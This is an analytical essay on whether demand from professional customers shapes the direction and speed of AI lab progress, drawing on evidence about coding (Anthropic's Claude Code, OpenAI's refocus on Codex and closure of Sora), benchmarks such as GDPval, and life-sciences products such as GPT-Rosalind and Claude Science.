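A lab can't use these expert comparisons directly as a reward, because experts would need more than 64 hours to judge 64 attempts at a single task. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Since professionals disagree in 29% of cases about which of two pieces of work is better, training can't simply aim at what professionals want.

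GDPval also leaves out much of what an employee does, including work in private software. Each task states exactly what is needed, and the model submits one answer, so GDPval doesn't test whether the model can find out what a client wants or work with colleagues. It selects occupations by total wages, a guess at how much employers might one day pay for AI, which can differ a lot from what they pay now.

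Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the 220 tasks, in which a panel of judges compares models with one another instead of with a human. It reports the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula, and the margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. OpenAI, which created the tasks, had no model in the top 15.

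Meta earns most of its money from advertising to consumers, yet its model does office work as well as Anthropic's. This suggests that a lab doesn't have to depend on business customers to build a model that professionals would want. However, Meta may still be aiming for those customers, or copying abilities that Anthropic had shown to be profitable.

### Watching people use the product

On Cheeky Pint, Amodei told Collison that contact with users is one reason Anthropic builds some products itself rather than leaving them to its customers. He said that a lab that only sells access through an API sees less of how people use the model and what they want, and "it may even be hard to know where the model really needs to go". In his view, many models seem good at coding but aren't good in the ways that matter to working programmers.

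This is an argument for a lab to have its own products, including consumer chatbots. When Amodei made it, most of Anthropic's sales came through the API, often to makers of coding tools such as Cursor. Cursor could see a programmer reject a suggestion and rewrite it by hand, while Anthropic might see only the next request. Barber and Denain mention Cursor among the companies that can build training tasks from their users' activity. A lab that serves professionals through another company can therefore earn a lot of money but learn relatively little from how they use its models.

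A lab may not have permission to train on the user activity it can see. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans unless the user opts out. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users on its free, Pro and Max plans for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions, with the setting on by default. Both companies exclude data from business plans and the API from training by default, as Rao said of Anthropic.

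The users who pay least therefore supply the most conversations, and a lab can also use their ratings as a reward, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up button. A bank pays far more, but its spreadsheets stay out of the training data. This helps explain why OpenAI paid former bankers to build new spreadsheets, since banks would be unlikely to hand over their own. Business customers also care about what data a lab keeps, and Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention issues among Anthropic's difficulties in the third quarter of 2026.

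Consumer terms also cover some professional use. A freelance programmer who uses Claude Code on a Max plan, for example, is doing paid, skilled work under those terms. If the programmer leaves the training permission on, Anthropic can train on sessions in which code failed and somebody fixed it. It has no equivalent access to a drug company's research.

Business customers can report problems, which a lab can then recreate for training. If an insurer complains that the model loses track of exclusions in long policies, researchers can write new policies with the same difficulty without using the insurer's files. Customers also test models before release. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early partners, but it came so late that it probably influenced the next model more than GPT-5.5.

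A complaint gives a lab much less information than thousands of recorded sessions. It reaches the lab only if an employee notices the failure and reports it, and the lab then has to choose among complaints from thousands of customers. Customers who spend the most, or whose problems are easiest to turn into graded tasks, will probably get more attention.

### Whether office training carries over to other work

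In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel raised with Amodei an objection he had made in a December 2025 essay. A new employee can learn a company's software on the job in a few days. If AI models could learn that way, or soon will, labs would have little reason to pay for training tasks on Excel, PowerPoint and Slack. Patel takes the fact that they do pay as a sign that models lack something basic to how humans learn, and that labs are adding skills one at a time to make up for it. He linked part of this objection to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, but wasn't sure Sutton would put it that way.

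Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't use environments to teach every skill separately. He compared them with the text that labs use in pretraining. GPT-1, a 2018 language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei expects models to gain untaught skills this way too, once the range of tasks is broad enough.

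He conceded that models need trillions of words to learn what people learn from far fewer. He called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it wouldn't matter in practice. He also said that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, but gave no figures. His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

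Their disagreement matters for both versions of Amodei's claim about customers. If training on spreadsheets improves little besides spreadsheet work, as Patel suspects, professional demand would strongly affect the direction of progress, because each field would get about as much improvement as somebody had paid for, and fields with few customers would improve later. Demand would have less effect on the overall speed of progress, since the lab would have to start again with each new field.

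If Amodei's reply to Patel is right, a bank's money could help improve a model's skill at biochemistry even if the lab spent it on training the model for financial tasks. Customer demand would then speed up progress in general but have less influence on which abilities a model gains.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over to tasks a model wasn't trained on. SemiAnalysis notes that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, the gains were greatest in subjects with checkable answers, which suggests limited carry-over to other subjects. A later model, o3, became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do so. Its general ability to zoom in on details and reason about them was enough. But locating a photograph also has a checkable answer, so this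 case doesn't support carry-over to work such as persuasive writing.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a founder who sells environments, said that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but improve other abilities less than some tasks do. A researcher wanted tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills, which makes sense only if training on one helps with the others. Both comments are consistent with training on one kind of work helping a lot with similar work and less with dissimilar work.

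Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the more recent GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a general index of ability. It also gained about 90 Elo points on long office projects and completed 69% of the objectives in a test of business software, up from 60%. But it fell by about 45 Elo points on the GDPval tasks, enough to lose roughly 56% of comparisons with the older model.

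Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have done less work on each task rather than lost skill. Either way, a lab can improve a model in general, and at most office work, without improving it at every kind of office work its customers might care about. We can't tell from these scores which training tasks caused which changes. A lab could find out by training two copies of a model, one with a set of office tasks and one without, and comparing them on work neither had practised.

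Labs' purchases are some indication that they have privately found that skills carry over only partly from one kind of task to another. If skills carried over perfectly, a lab could train on cheap mathematics problems and would have no reason to consider paying $300,000 for a copy of Slack. If skills didn't carry over at all, a few hundred tasks in a copy of Excel would hardly be worth buying, because no bank wants those exact spreadsheets.

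## Coding as the first priority at Anthropic and then at OpenAI

Coding is the AI ability most likely to have improved because of professional demand. Programmers notice a better model within hours, their employers pay for it, and a program can check much of the work, so labs can readily train models to meet the demand. Anthropic made coding a priority first, and OpenAI followed after Anthropic had shown how much businesses would pay.

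### How Anthropic came to it

When Kantrowitz asked Amodei on the Big Technology Podcast how Anthropic had chosen coding, Amodei said that the company had been trying to make its model "better at a bunch of stuff" and that coding had stood out as especially valuable. A year or a year and a half before the interview, one of the best engineers he had ever worked with tried a new version. The engineer had found every earlier model useless for coding, but this one did something the engineer couldn't do.

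Programmers adopted the model quickly after its release, around the time companies selling AI coding tools, such as Cursor and Windsurf, became popular. Amodei said that when Anthropic saw this, "we kind of doubled down on it".

In his account, the ability came first, then the demand, then the extra investment, so the original cause was on the supply side. Anthropic earned so little in 2023 that its customers can't have had much influence on a model that impressed an engineer in the first half of 2024, though they could have influenced later models.

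Amodei said that each of the next four or five models was substantially better at coding than the one before. He also recalled that scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed real problems in existing software, had risen from about 3% to between 72 and 80% in 18 months. That period begins around January 2024, so some of the rise probably came before Anthropic increased its focus on coding, and he didn't say how much.

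Amodei also did not say what doubling down involved. It could have meant more researchers, computing or training tasks. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at code, Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't discuss this publicly, and added only that every version has improvements in design, data and training methods.

In February 2026 he told Patel that he wasn't sure he would have predicted the direction of code. This remark fits this order of events, since a company that had planned from the start to sell to programmers would hardly have been surprised. But it fits the supply-push explanation equally well, because Anthropic may have discovered that models learn to code more easily than other things.

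There is better evidence from early 2025 that demand affected Anthropic's training. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek newspaper's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, compares the two labs' first reasoning models. OpenAI's models, released in autumn 2024, were suited to coding but couldn't handle more complicated jobs because of shortcomings in their training. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 a few months later and said it had concentrated on "real-world tasks" that reflected how businesses used AI.

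Both labs were using reinforcement learning, and both could check code automatically. They seem to have chosen different problems to train on, and Anthropic says it chose its problems with business users in mind. Claude Code launched in February 2025, and Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

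### OpenAI's change of course

In late 2025 OpenAI was busy with consumer products. According to WTOP, Altman was promoting a partnership with Disney on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, launching a plan to sell ads in ChatGPT, and considering whether to let paying adults use the chatbot for erotica. OpenAI also had a web browser called Atlas and was working on consumer devices. In *22 March 2026*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Evans (2026) interprets these projects as experiments by a company looking for something more durable than a model that rivals can match.

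OpenAI announced its own coding product, Codex, in May 2025, but it did worse than the company had hoped. Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper that also summarised the Journal's article, reports that people found Codex disappointing in speed and ease of use, while developers liked Claude Code. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* carries the Journal's own text, which attributes OpenAI's difficulties to a misreading of the market. Altman had bet that more people would subscribe to ChatGPT, but the success of Claude Code showed that there was more money in selling tools to programmers and their employers.

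In March 2026, OpenAI's executives told staff that they were changing course. Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, said the company could not "miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to eMarketer's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools*. She said it had to get productivity right, particularly for businesses. She also called Anthropic's growing popularity a "wake-up call" and complained that OpenAI's many projects were slowing it down and lowering quality, according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*.

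The change extended to research. Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* that Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding which areas to give lower priority. OpenAI declined to comment.

Sora was the first big project that OpenAI cut. On 24 March, the company announced that it would close the app, six months after launching it, and stop selling access to the model through its API. A Disney team heard about the decision half an hour after meeting with OpenAI about a Sora project, according to iTnews' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora*. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters, but the deal never closed.

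Video generation takes a lot of computing power, and a person familiar with the matter told iTnews that running Sora had left other teams with less. In April, Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by WTOP that dropping Sora was "a little heartbreaking", but "we need to make sure that our new model that's coming has enough compute".

OpenAI said this model, code-named Spud, was for "high-value professional work" and promised stronger reasoning, better follow-through and more reliable results. Spud is presumably GPT‑5.5, which OpenAI announced the same month. Friar didn't say whether the computing was needed to train Spud or to serve customers after its release. If it was to serve customers, closing Sora helped OpenAI sell the model but didn't make it more capable.

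Codex replaced ChatGPT as OpenAI's central product. OpenAI released a desktop version of Codex in February, and in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, Heath (2026) described Codex as the centre of a major shift in which OpenAI was winding down side projects to free resources. In the summer, Heath spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters for a TIME cover story and interviewed more than 20 people, including executives, customers and competitors. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of that story, OpenAI had concentrated computing power and staff on Codex and built its abilities into a version of ChatGPT for work.

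According to the story, OpenAI's models did well in rankings, but the company thought it had focused mainly on whether they could solve problems under laboratory conditions and paid too little attention to what programmers need. For example, programmers need a model that can resume an interrupted job or bring together a large number of files. If OpenAI acted on this, customers' needs changed what its researchers worked on, which is the third link in Amodei's argument.

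Altman admitted to Heath that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in product direction and pretraining research. Only product direction is about customers. Better pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, so OpenAI could have fallen behind in coding partly because its underlying models weren't good enough, regardless of what it had chosen to sell.

### How OpenAI's executives replied

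OpenAI's executives have conceded that Anthropic got ahead, but not that it will stay ahead. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, told employees in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic's focus on coding "gave them an early wedge". She expected OpenAI to have the advantage as businesses began using AI for more than software, because it was building more computing capacity. In July, Altman wrote that the past 12 months had not been OpenAI's best, which he called "mostly my fault", and predicted that the next 12 would be its best. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whom the company had put in charge of revamping its products, told journalists that it now felt like a "really humming machine".

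In her memo, Dresser disagrees with Anthropic's strategy less than she seems to. Like Anthropic, she expects most of the money to come from professional work, and she disputes only which lab is better placed to earn it. Her view implies that labs could be prioritizing coding only temporarily, and could move on to other office work as more employers start to pay for it.

Evans was sceptical of the refocusing for a different reason. He thought it was still unclear what the right product was or what advantage OpenAI would have over its competitors. OpenAI's behaviour lent his doubts some support. In early April, within weeks of warning about side quests, Simo announced that the company was buying a talk show, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports.

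### Other reasons for closing Sora

OpenAI had reasons to close Sora that were unrelated to programmers. Monthly downloads of the app fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*. Film studios objected to users making videos with their characters, and experts warned of misinformation. Even a lab focused only on consumers might have closed an expensive app that was losing users.

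OpenAI was also preparing to go public. Business Today's *OpenAI kills Sora as Sam Altman bets the company on coders* suggests that the company was simplifying its business for investors. This motive is hard to separate from demand, because investors like business customers for their revenue. But OpenAI may have been responding to investors' beliefs about the market as much as to the customers themselves.

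Not all of Sora's resources went to coding. The Indian Express reported that the team would turn to robotics and to simulating the physical world, neither of which had many paying customers. In November OpenAI disbanded its robotics team too. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved the researchers to other teams because its general-purpose models had started running robots. OpenAI's reason was apparently technical rather than commercial.

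OpenAI's decision to close Sora may not last either. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back. Google and xAI had continued to develop video models. If OpenAI returns to video, the closure will look more like a response to a shortage of computing power than a lasting choice of direction.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

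OpenAI's change of course resembles an experiment, because the same lab, with many of the same researchers, focused first on consumers and then on professionals. If professional demand speeds up progress, OpenAI's models should have improved faster after March 2026 than before.

However, OpenAI was less focused on consumers in the earlier period than its product announcements suggest. In 2025 it was already collecting spreadsheets from former bankers and building GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. In December 2025 it released GPT‑5.2, which Segye Ilbo describes as specialised in coding and professional work.

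The GDPval scores also don't fit well with a change in March, because OpenAI made most of its measured progress on professional work before it made such work its main priority. Its models gained 57 points between GPT-4o and GPT‑5.2, while the company was still promoting Sora, and another 14 by the month after Simo's speech. The smaller second gain doesn't mean that progress slowed, because a model that already scores 71% has less room to improve.

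GPT‑5.5 came out too soon for the March decision to have influenced it much. Labs need months to plan and train a frontier model, so OpenAI must have made the main choices while consumer products were still a high priority. The decision is more likely to have influenced GPT‑5.6 Sol, which followed in the summer, and Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. By then, though, OpenAI also had more computing power, newer methods and its own models helping with the research, any of which could have improved Astra without a change of customers.

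A comparison with another lab could help remove such influences. Google kept working on video, and in April its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below GPT‑5.5 on GDPval. Google's models might have improved more slowly at office work because the company didn't refocus, but OpenAI designed the benchmark and reported the scores, and the two companies differ in many other ways. Scores from a single date also can't show which lab was improving faster.

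The episode is stronger evidence that demand from professional users affects the direction of AI development than that it affects the speed. Before March, OpenAI divided its computing power among video, a browser, a chatbot and a coding agent, and afterwards it gave more to the coding agent. The executives who made this change cited the business market and Anthropic's success as reasons. The overall pace of capability gains may not have changed.

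### Three reasons to train a model on code

Customers' willingness to pay is only one reason a lab might put coding first. Code also suits reinforcement learning because a program can test it. And a lab's own researchers and engineers write code, so a model that codes better can help them build its successor. Amodei told Kantrowitz that coding interested him because customers adopt it fast and because getting better at it "actually helps you to develop the next model".

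These explanations lead to different predictions. If labs put coding first mainly because customers pay for it, they should turn next to other work that professionals pay well for, even if it is hard to score. Within coding, they should train models more for the routine maintenance of large programs that companies need than for programming-contest puzzles.

If automatic checking matters most, models should improve about as much at code as at mathematics and other checkable subjects that hardly anyone pays for. Every lab's models should also become good at code at about the same time, whoever its customers are.

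A lab that mainly wants help with its own research should favour the skills its researchers need, such as running experiments and writing training code. It should use its best model heavily itself, even when it could sell the computing power to customers, and keep improving the model's coding even if customers stop paying more for further gains.

It is hard to tell which explanation is right because each would lead a lab to prioritize coding. In an example with invented numbers, a lab is choosing one skill to train for and estimates what each skill would be worth over a year.

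| Skill | Extra revenue from customers | Savings in the lab's own research | Cost of training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $30 million | $15 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| Legal writing | $40 million | $1 million | $30 million | $11 million |
| Mathematics | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | $0 |

The lab chooses coding. If customers would pay nothing extra for any of the three skills, the lab would still gain $5 million from coding and lose money on the other two. If the lab had no use for any of these skills in its own research, it would gain $20 million from coding and $10 million from legal writing. If code were as hard to score as legal writing and training for it cost $30 million, coding would gain the lab $15 million and still come first. The lab would choose coding without any one of these three advantages, so none of them alone explains the choice.

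Without customers, the lab's gain from coding falls from $35 million to $5 million, which leaves it much less reason to expand the training and much less money to do it with. In this example, professional demand affects how fast coding improves but not whether the lab chooses it. With slightly different numbers, it would affect both. If coding saved the lab only $5 million in research, the lab would lose $5 million by training for it without customers, so it wouldn't do so.

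### How much of its own code Claude writes

Anthropic has published figures on how much it uses Claude to build Claude. Before Claude Code launched, Claude's share of the company's code was in the "low single-digits", according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reported by Fortune (2026). By September, it wrote more than 90% of contributions, according to the company's prospectus.

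All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they reflect well on the coding agent it sells. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without people correcting it. Anthropic warns investors that several of its operating figures have not been independently verified.

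The figures don't form a consistent series either. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models were already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. That is more than Anthropic's minimum of 80% for May, so the two figures probably measure different things. The figures of 80% for May and 90% for September therefore don't show that the share grew by ten points in four months.

Anthropic also disclosed that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. We can check this against the 90% figure. Suppose the average engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, and 4,500 in 2026. If Claude wrote 90% of the 4,500, the engineer still wrote 450, or 4.5 times as many as before. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic says its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's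 work. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the engineer to write no more than 100 lines. So either Claude's share is well above 90%, or Anthropic measures contributions by something other than the volume of code.

More code doesn't mean proportionately more progress. Patel objected to Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into a form a computer can run, already write all the lines of software in a sense. He also saw no flood of new software outside, though people were starting many projects with Claude Code. Amodei agreed that the share of lines a model writes is "a very weak criterion". He distinguished it from the share of an engineer's tasks a model completes, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. A model could write every line of code and still leave engineers with most of the work of deciding what to build and finding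 out whether it works.

What Anthropic gives up to get Claude's help is a better measure of how much it values that help. In April 2026, its staff's use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, was worth more than the company spent on personnel that month, excluding stock compensation. The value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic could supply during this period, so it could presumably have sold some of what its staff used. Letting its engineers use this much suggests that Anthropic cared about more than this year's revenue.

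The comparison with personnel costs overstates what Anthropic gives up, because Anthropic pays only for the computing behind each token, which costs much less than customers pay. Staff use Claude for sales and operations as well as research. Still, the rise of more than 250-fold in eight months far outpaced Anthropic's revenue growth over the same period.

Anthropic says it expects this use to pay for itself. Its prospectus describes a feedback loop in which Claude runs experiments, prepares training data, carries out evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code for the next Claude. The company credits the loop with discoveries that let it train and run models with less computing power. In the earlier formula for revenue and training cost, such discoveries raise k, so each dollar spent on training earns more.

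Anthropic gives no estimate of how much faster its models improve because of the loop. Infobae cites an analysis arguing that the productivity figures don't prove Claude caused the gains. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic's headcount rose from 940 to 5,300 and its computing budget grew enormously, so its models would have improved a lot even if engineers had written all the code themselves.

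OpenAI wants the same kind of help. According to the summary by 爱范儿, the company demonstrated an automated researcher that can do a week of a junior AI researcher's work, and 16 agents working together on a research-level mathematics problem. The agents in Codex therefore serve two purposes at OpenAI as well, and we can't tell from its decision to concentrate on them how much each purpose influenced that decision.

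### Evidence that helps to separate the reasons

The order of events suggests that Anthropic increased its focus on coding because of customer demand rather than internal use. Amodei places that decision around the time Cursor and similar tools became popular, before Claude Code existed. Claude was then writing at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Customers were already paying, while Anthropic still mainly hoped for a benefit to its own research. Amodei may have given that hope a lot of weight, since he had expected rapid progress for years, but he said the model's popularity prompted the decision.

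The two labs' first reasoning models help separate the effect of customer demand from that of automatic checking. Programs can check solutions to contest problems as easily as repairs to a company's software, and often more easily. If ease of checking had been the only influence, both labs would have trained for contests and similar puzzles. Anthropic says it emphasized business tasks instead, and OpenAI later regretted paying them too little attention. Automatic checking made progress in code possible, but customers seem to have influenced which kind of coding improved.

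This evidence comes largely from one newspaper investigation and the companies' own accounts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe Sonnet 3.7 as a model for business, and OpenAI had a reason to attribute its lost ground to a mistake it could now correct. Neither lab has published the mix of tasks it trained on.

OpenAI's researchers had known for years that programs could check code and that better coding would help them in their own work, but the company still spent heavily on Sora. By March 2026, however, Anthropic was earning billions from programmers, and OpenAI's executives referred to this when they explained their decision to prioritize coding. Demand is therefore the most likely reason for the timing of the decision. The main alternative is that coding agents had recently become good enough to speed up research, which would have made them more attractive to OpenAI even without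 customers.

Labs' early concentration on code suggests that total wages are a poor guide to what they train for. OpenAI chose the 44 occupations in GDPval by their total wages, and software developers are only one of them. If labs had allocated their early effort according to what employers spend on each kind of work, they would have divided it much more evenly among software, law, finance, nursing and sales.

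But some employers start paying for AI sooner than others. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and startups adopt a product like Claude Code many months before a large company that sells food, which needs approval from its lawyers and security staff. A programmer can install Claude Code and start work the same day. Fast adoption can therefore explain why labs began with programmers, even if automatic checking and internal use played no part.

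Demand may also explain why the labs shifted from buying mathematics tasks to buying office tasks, such as updating customer records. The labs' own use of their models can't explain the shift, because skill with customer records does little for AI research. Automatic checking explains it only in part, because mathematics is easier to check than office work.

These reasons could become easier to separate if programmers' spending levels off. A lab that trained for code mainly because customers paid would then move researchers and computing power to other work, while a lab that mainly wanted help with its own research would keep training for code. So far, Anthropic's revenue and its own use of Claude have grown together. Coding agents have also acquired abilities that few customers requested, including skill at breaking into computer systems.

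## Pharmaceutical research as a test of the argument

Amodei's example was a drug company paying ten times more for a model that had improved from undergraduate to PhD level in biochemistry. Several large drug companies now use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or both, so we can compare the example with what they bought.

### Novo Nordisk's trial reports

On Cheeky Pint, Amodei's main example of a drug company using Claude was Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic. After a clinical trial, a company writes a clinical study report, which sets out the statistics and side effects. Amodei said that the report normally takes about nine weeks to write, and that Claude could write it in five minutes, after which a person spent a few days checking it.

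Other accounts give different figures. Anthropic's customer story, *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, says the time fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, by MongoDB, which supplies the system's database, puts the original time at 12 weeks, and Wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants* (2025) puts it at about 15. All three compare the old process with the time a machine needs to produce a draft. Waheed Jowiya, who directs digitalisation strategy at Novo Nordisk, told Anthropic that writing times had fallen by 90%. That would reduce ten weeks to about one, which is close to the few days Amodei gives for checking.

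Claude writes the reports inside a system called NovoScribe. For each section, the system looks up text that Novo Nordisk's experts have already approved, adds the details of the trial, and gives both to Claude to write from. Claude has to be accurate and consistent over as many as 300 pages, but it doesn't have to work out which molecule might treat obesity, because the biochemists did that years earlier. The system saves time for medical writers, who had averaged 2.3 reports a year each.

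Novo Nordisk cared about the quality of the model. It began testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Wallstreetcn presented the result as a sign that AI had become reliable enough for sensitive documents. This supports the first step in Amodei's argument, that professionals notice improvements, although the improvement they noticed here was in reliability.

The second link, higher payment, looks much weaker. Wallstreetcn reported that Novo Nordisk was spending less on Claude in a year than it paid a single writer. Yet Anthropic estimates that each day's delay in bringing a drug to market can cost a company up to $15 million in potential revenue. Even at a hundredth of that figure, saving a few weeks would be worth far more than a writer's annual salary.

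A rough calculation shows how the bill can be so small. A 300-page report contains perhaps 150,000 words, or 200,000 tokens. At mid-2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4, writing it once costs $3. If Claude reads 100 tokens of source material for every token it writes, the reading costs another $60. Twenty drafts would then cost about $1,260. Under usage-based billing, Novo Nordisk pays for the amount of text regardless of its value, so its bill for these reports would stay the same if Claude learned much more biochemistry.

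Novo Nordisk has since bought something closer to Amodei's example from OpenAI, his main competitor. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to find promising drug candidates more quickly, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI debuts AI model GPT-Rosalind to speed up drug discovery*. Because it buys from both labs, Novo Nordisk can now compare their prices.

### Three products for scientists

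Anthropic launched its first product for the field, Claude for Life Sciences, in October 2025. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences*, scientists had typically used Claude for separate tasks such as writing statistical code or summarising papers, and drug companies had also used it in areas such as sales. Anthropic now wanted Claude to help with the whole process, including reviewing literature, suggesting hypotheses, drafting laboratory protocols, analysing genetic data and preparing documents for regulators.

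SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) described the product as a customised version of Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic said the product combined a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with connections to scientific databases and laboratory software, and with instructions for particular procedures. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a test of understanding laboratory protocols, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and a human baseline of 0.79. Claude therefore passed the human baseline through an upgrade to a model that Anthropic also sold to programmers and banks.

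McKay points out in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* that Anthropic didn't explain how it ran the test. He also reports that Sanofi, the French drug company, says most of its employees use Claude daily. Most of a drug company's staff don't do biochemistry, so much of this use is presumably ordinary office work. Buntz (2025) names AbbVie and Genmab as other customers in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*.

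OpenAI went further in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model built specifically for biology and drug research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists tasks such as reviewing evidence, interpreting DNA and protein sequences, and planning experiments. Its named customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the equipment supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. On LABBench2, a benchmark of research tasks, GPT-Rosalind outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks.

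OpenAI also compared Rosalind with human experts, using unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. The tasks were to predict what a sequence does and to write new sequences. Compared with 57 earlier scores by human experts, Rosalind's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for writing sequences, so about nine of the human scores were higher on the writing task.

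Taking the best of ten attempts raises the ranking considerably. If each attempt had a one-in-four chance of passing the 95th percentile, the best of ten would pass it 94% of the time. A company that can cheaply test ten predictions may not mind this, but one that can afford to test only one would get a much worse result than the ranking suggests.

In June OpenAI updated Rosalind, combining the coding and tool use of its general model GPT-5.5 with more knowledge of chemistry and genetics. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) compares the two models on three tests that OpenAI designed.

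| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into useful drugs | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| LabWorkBench | Fixing and improving laboratory experiments | 55.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 88 to 94% as high as Rosalind on each test. The model that OpenAI sold to everyone therefore already had most of the biological ability these tests measured, and the specialist version added a little more. This is consistent with demand from drug companies influencing the direction of training, but that influence looks small compared with the contribution of the shared model.

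OpenAI also reports that Rosalind led on LifeSciBench, a broader benchmark that the company built and outside experts judged. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* that the ranking leaves out Anthropic's models, so it can't show which lab a drug company should prefer.

Anthropic released Claude Science on 30 June 2026. Poltorak (2026), in *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help*, calls it Anthropic's answer to GPT-Rosalind, but it is an app, not a new model. Its general agent plans the work, searches more than 60 scientific databases and runs analyses on the laboratory's own computers, and another agent checks citations and calculations. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) gives examples from users but no benchmark scores.

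Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that travel to a particular organ, used the app to choose targets for its latest experiments. The company said the app stood out from a general coding assistant because it could do the whole job, from gathering data to ranking candidates, while taking past projects into account. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used it to draft about ten long literature reviews, each of which could previously have taken his team up to two years. His team is still refining the agents that check the drafts.

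Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said the app let his group analyse inherited risks of brain tumours in about a tenth of the time. His group validated the results independently. Of the examples, this is the closest to an outside check, although Anthropic chose which users to feature.

These users valued long, careful work with many tools more than knowledge of biochemistry alone. Claude Science relies on specialist biology models, including Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, for some of that knowledge. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, similarly presents the agents in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) as a way to take over slow analysis and coordination so that people can make the discoveries.

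### The price of biological expertise

If drug companies would pay ten times more for expertise in biology, we might expect labs to charge extra for it. So far, OpenAI has charged little or nothing extra. These are its prices for a million tokens in November 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model | Intended for | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General use | $10 | $50 |
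| GPT-6 Rosalind | Life sciences | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Computer security | $20 | $100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General use (newer) | $8 | $40 |

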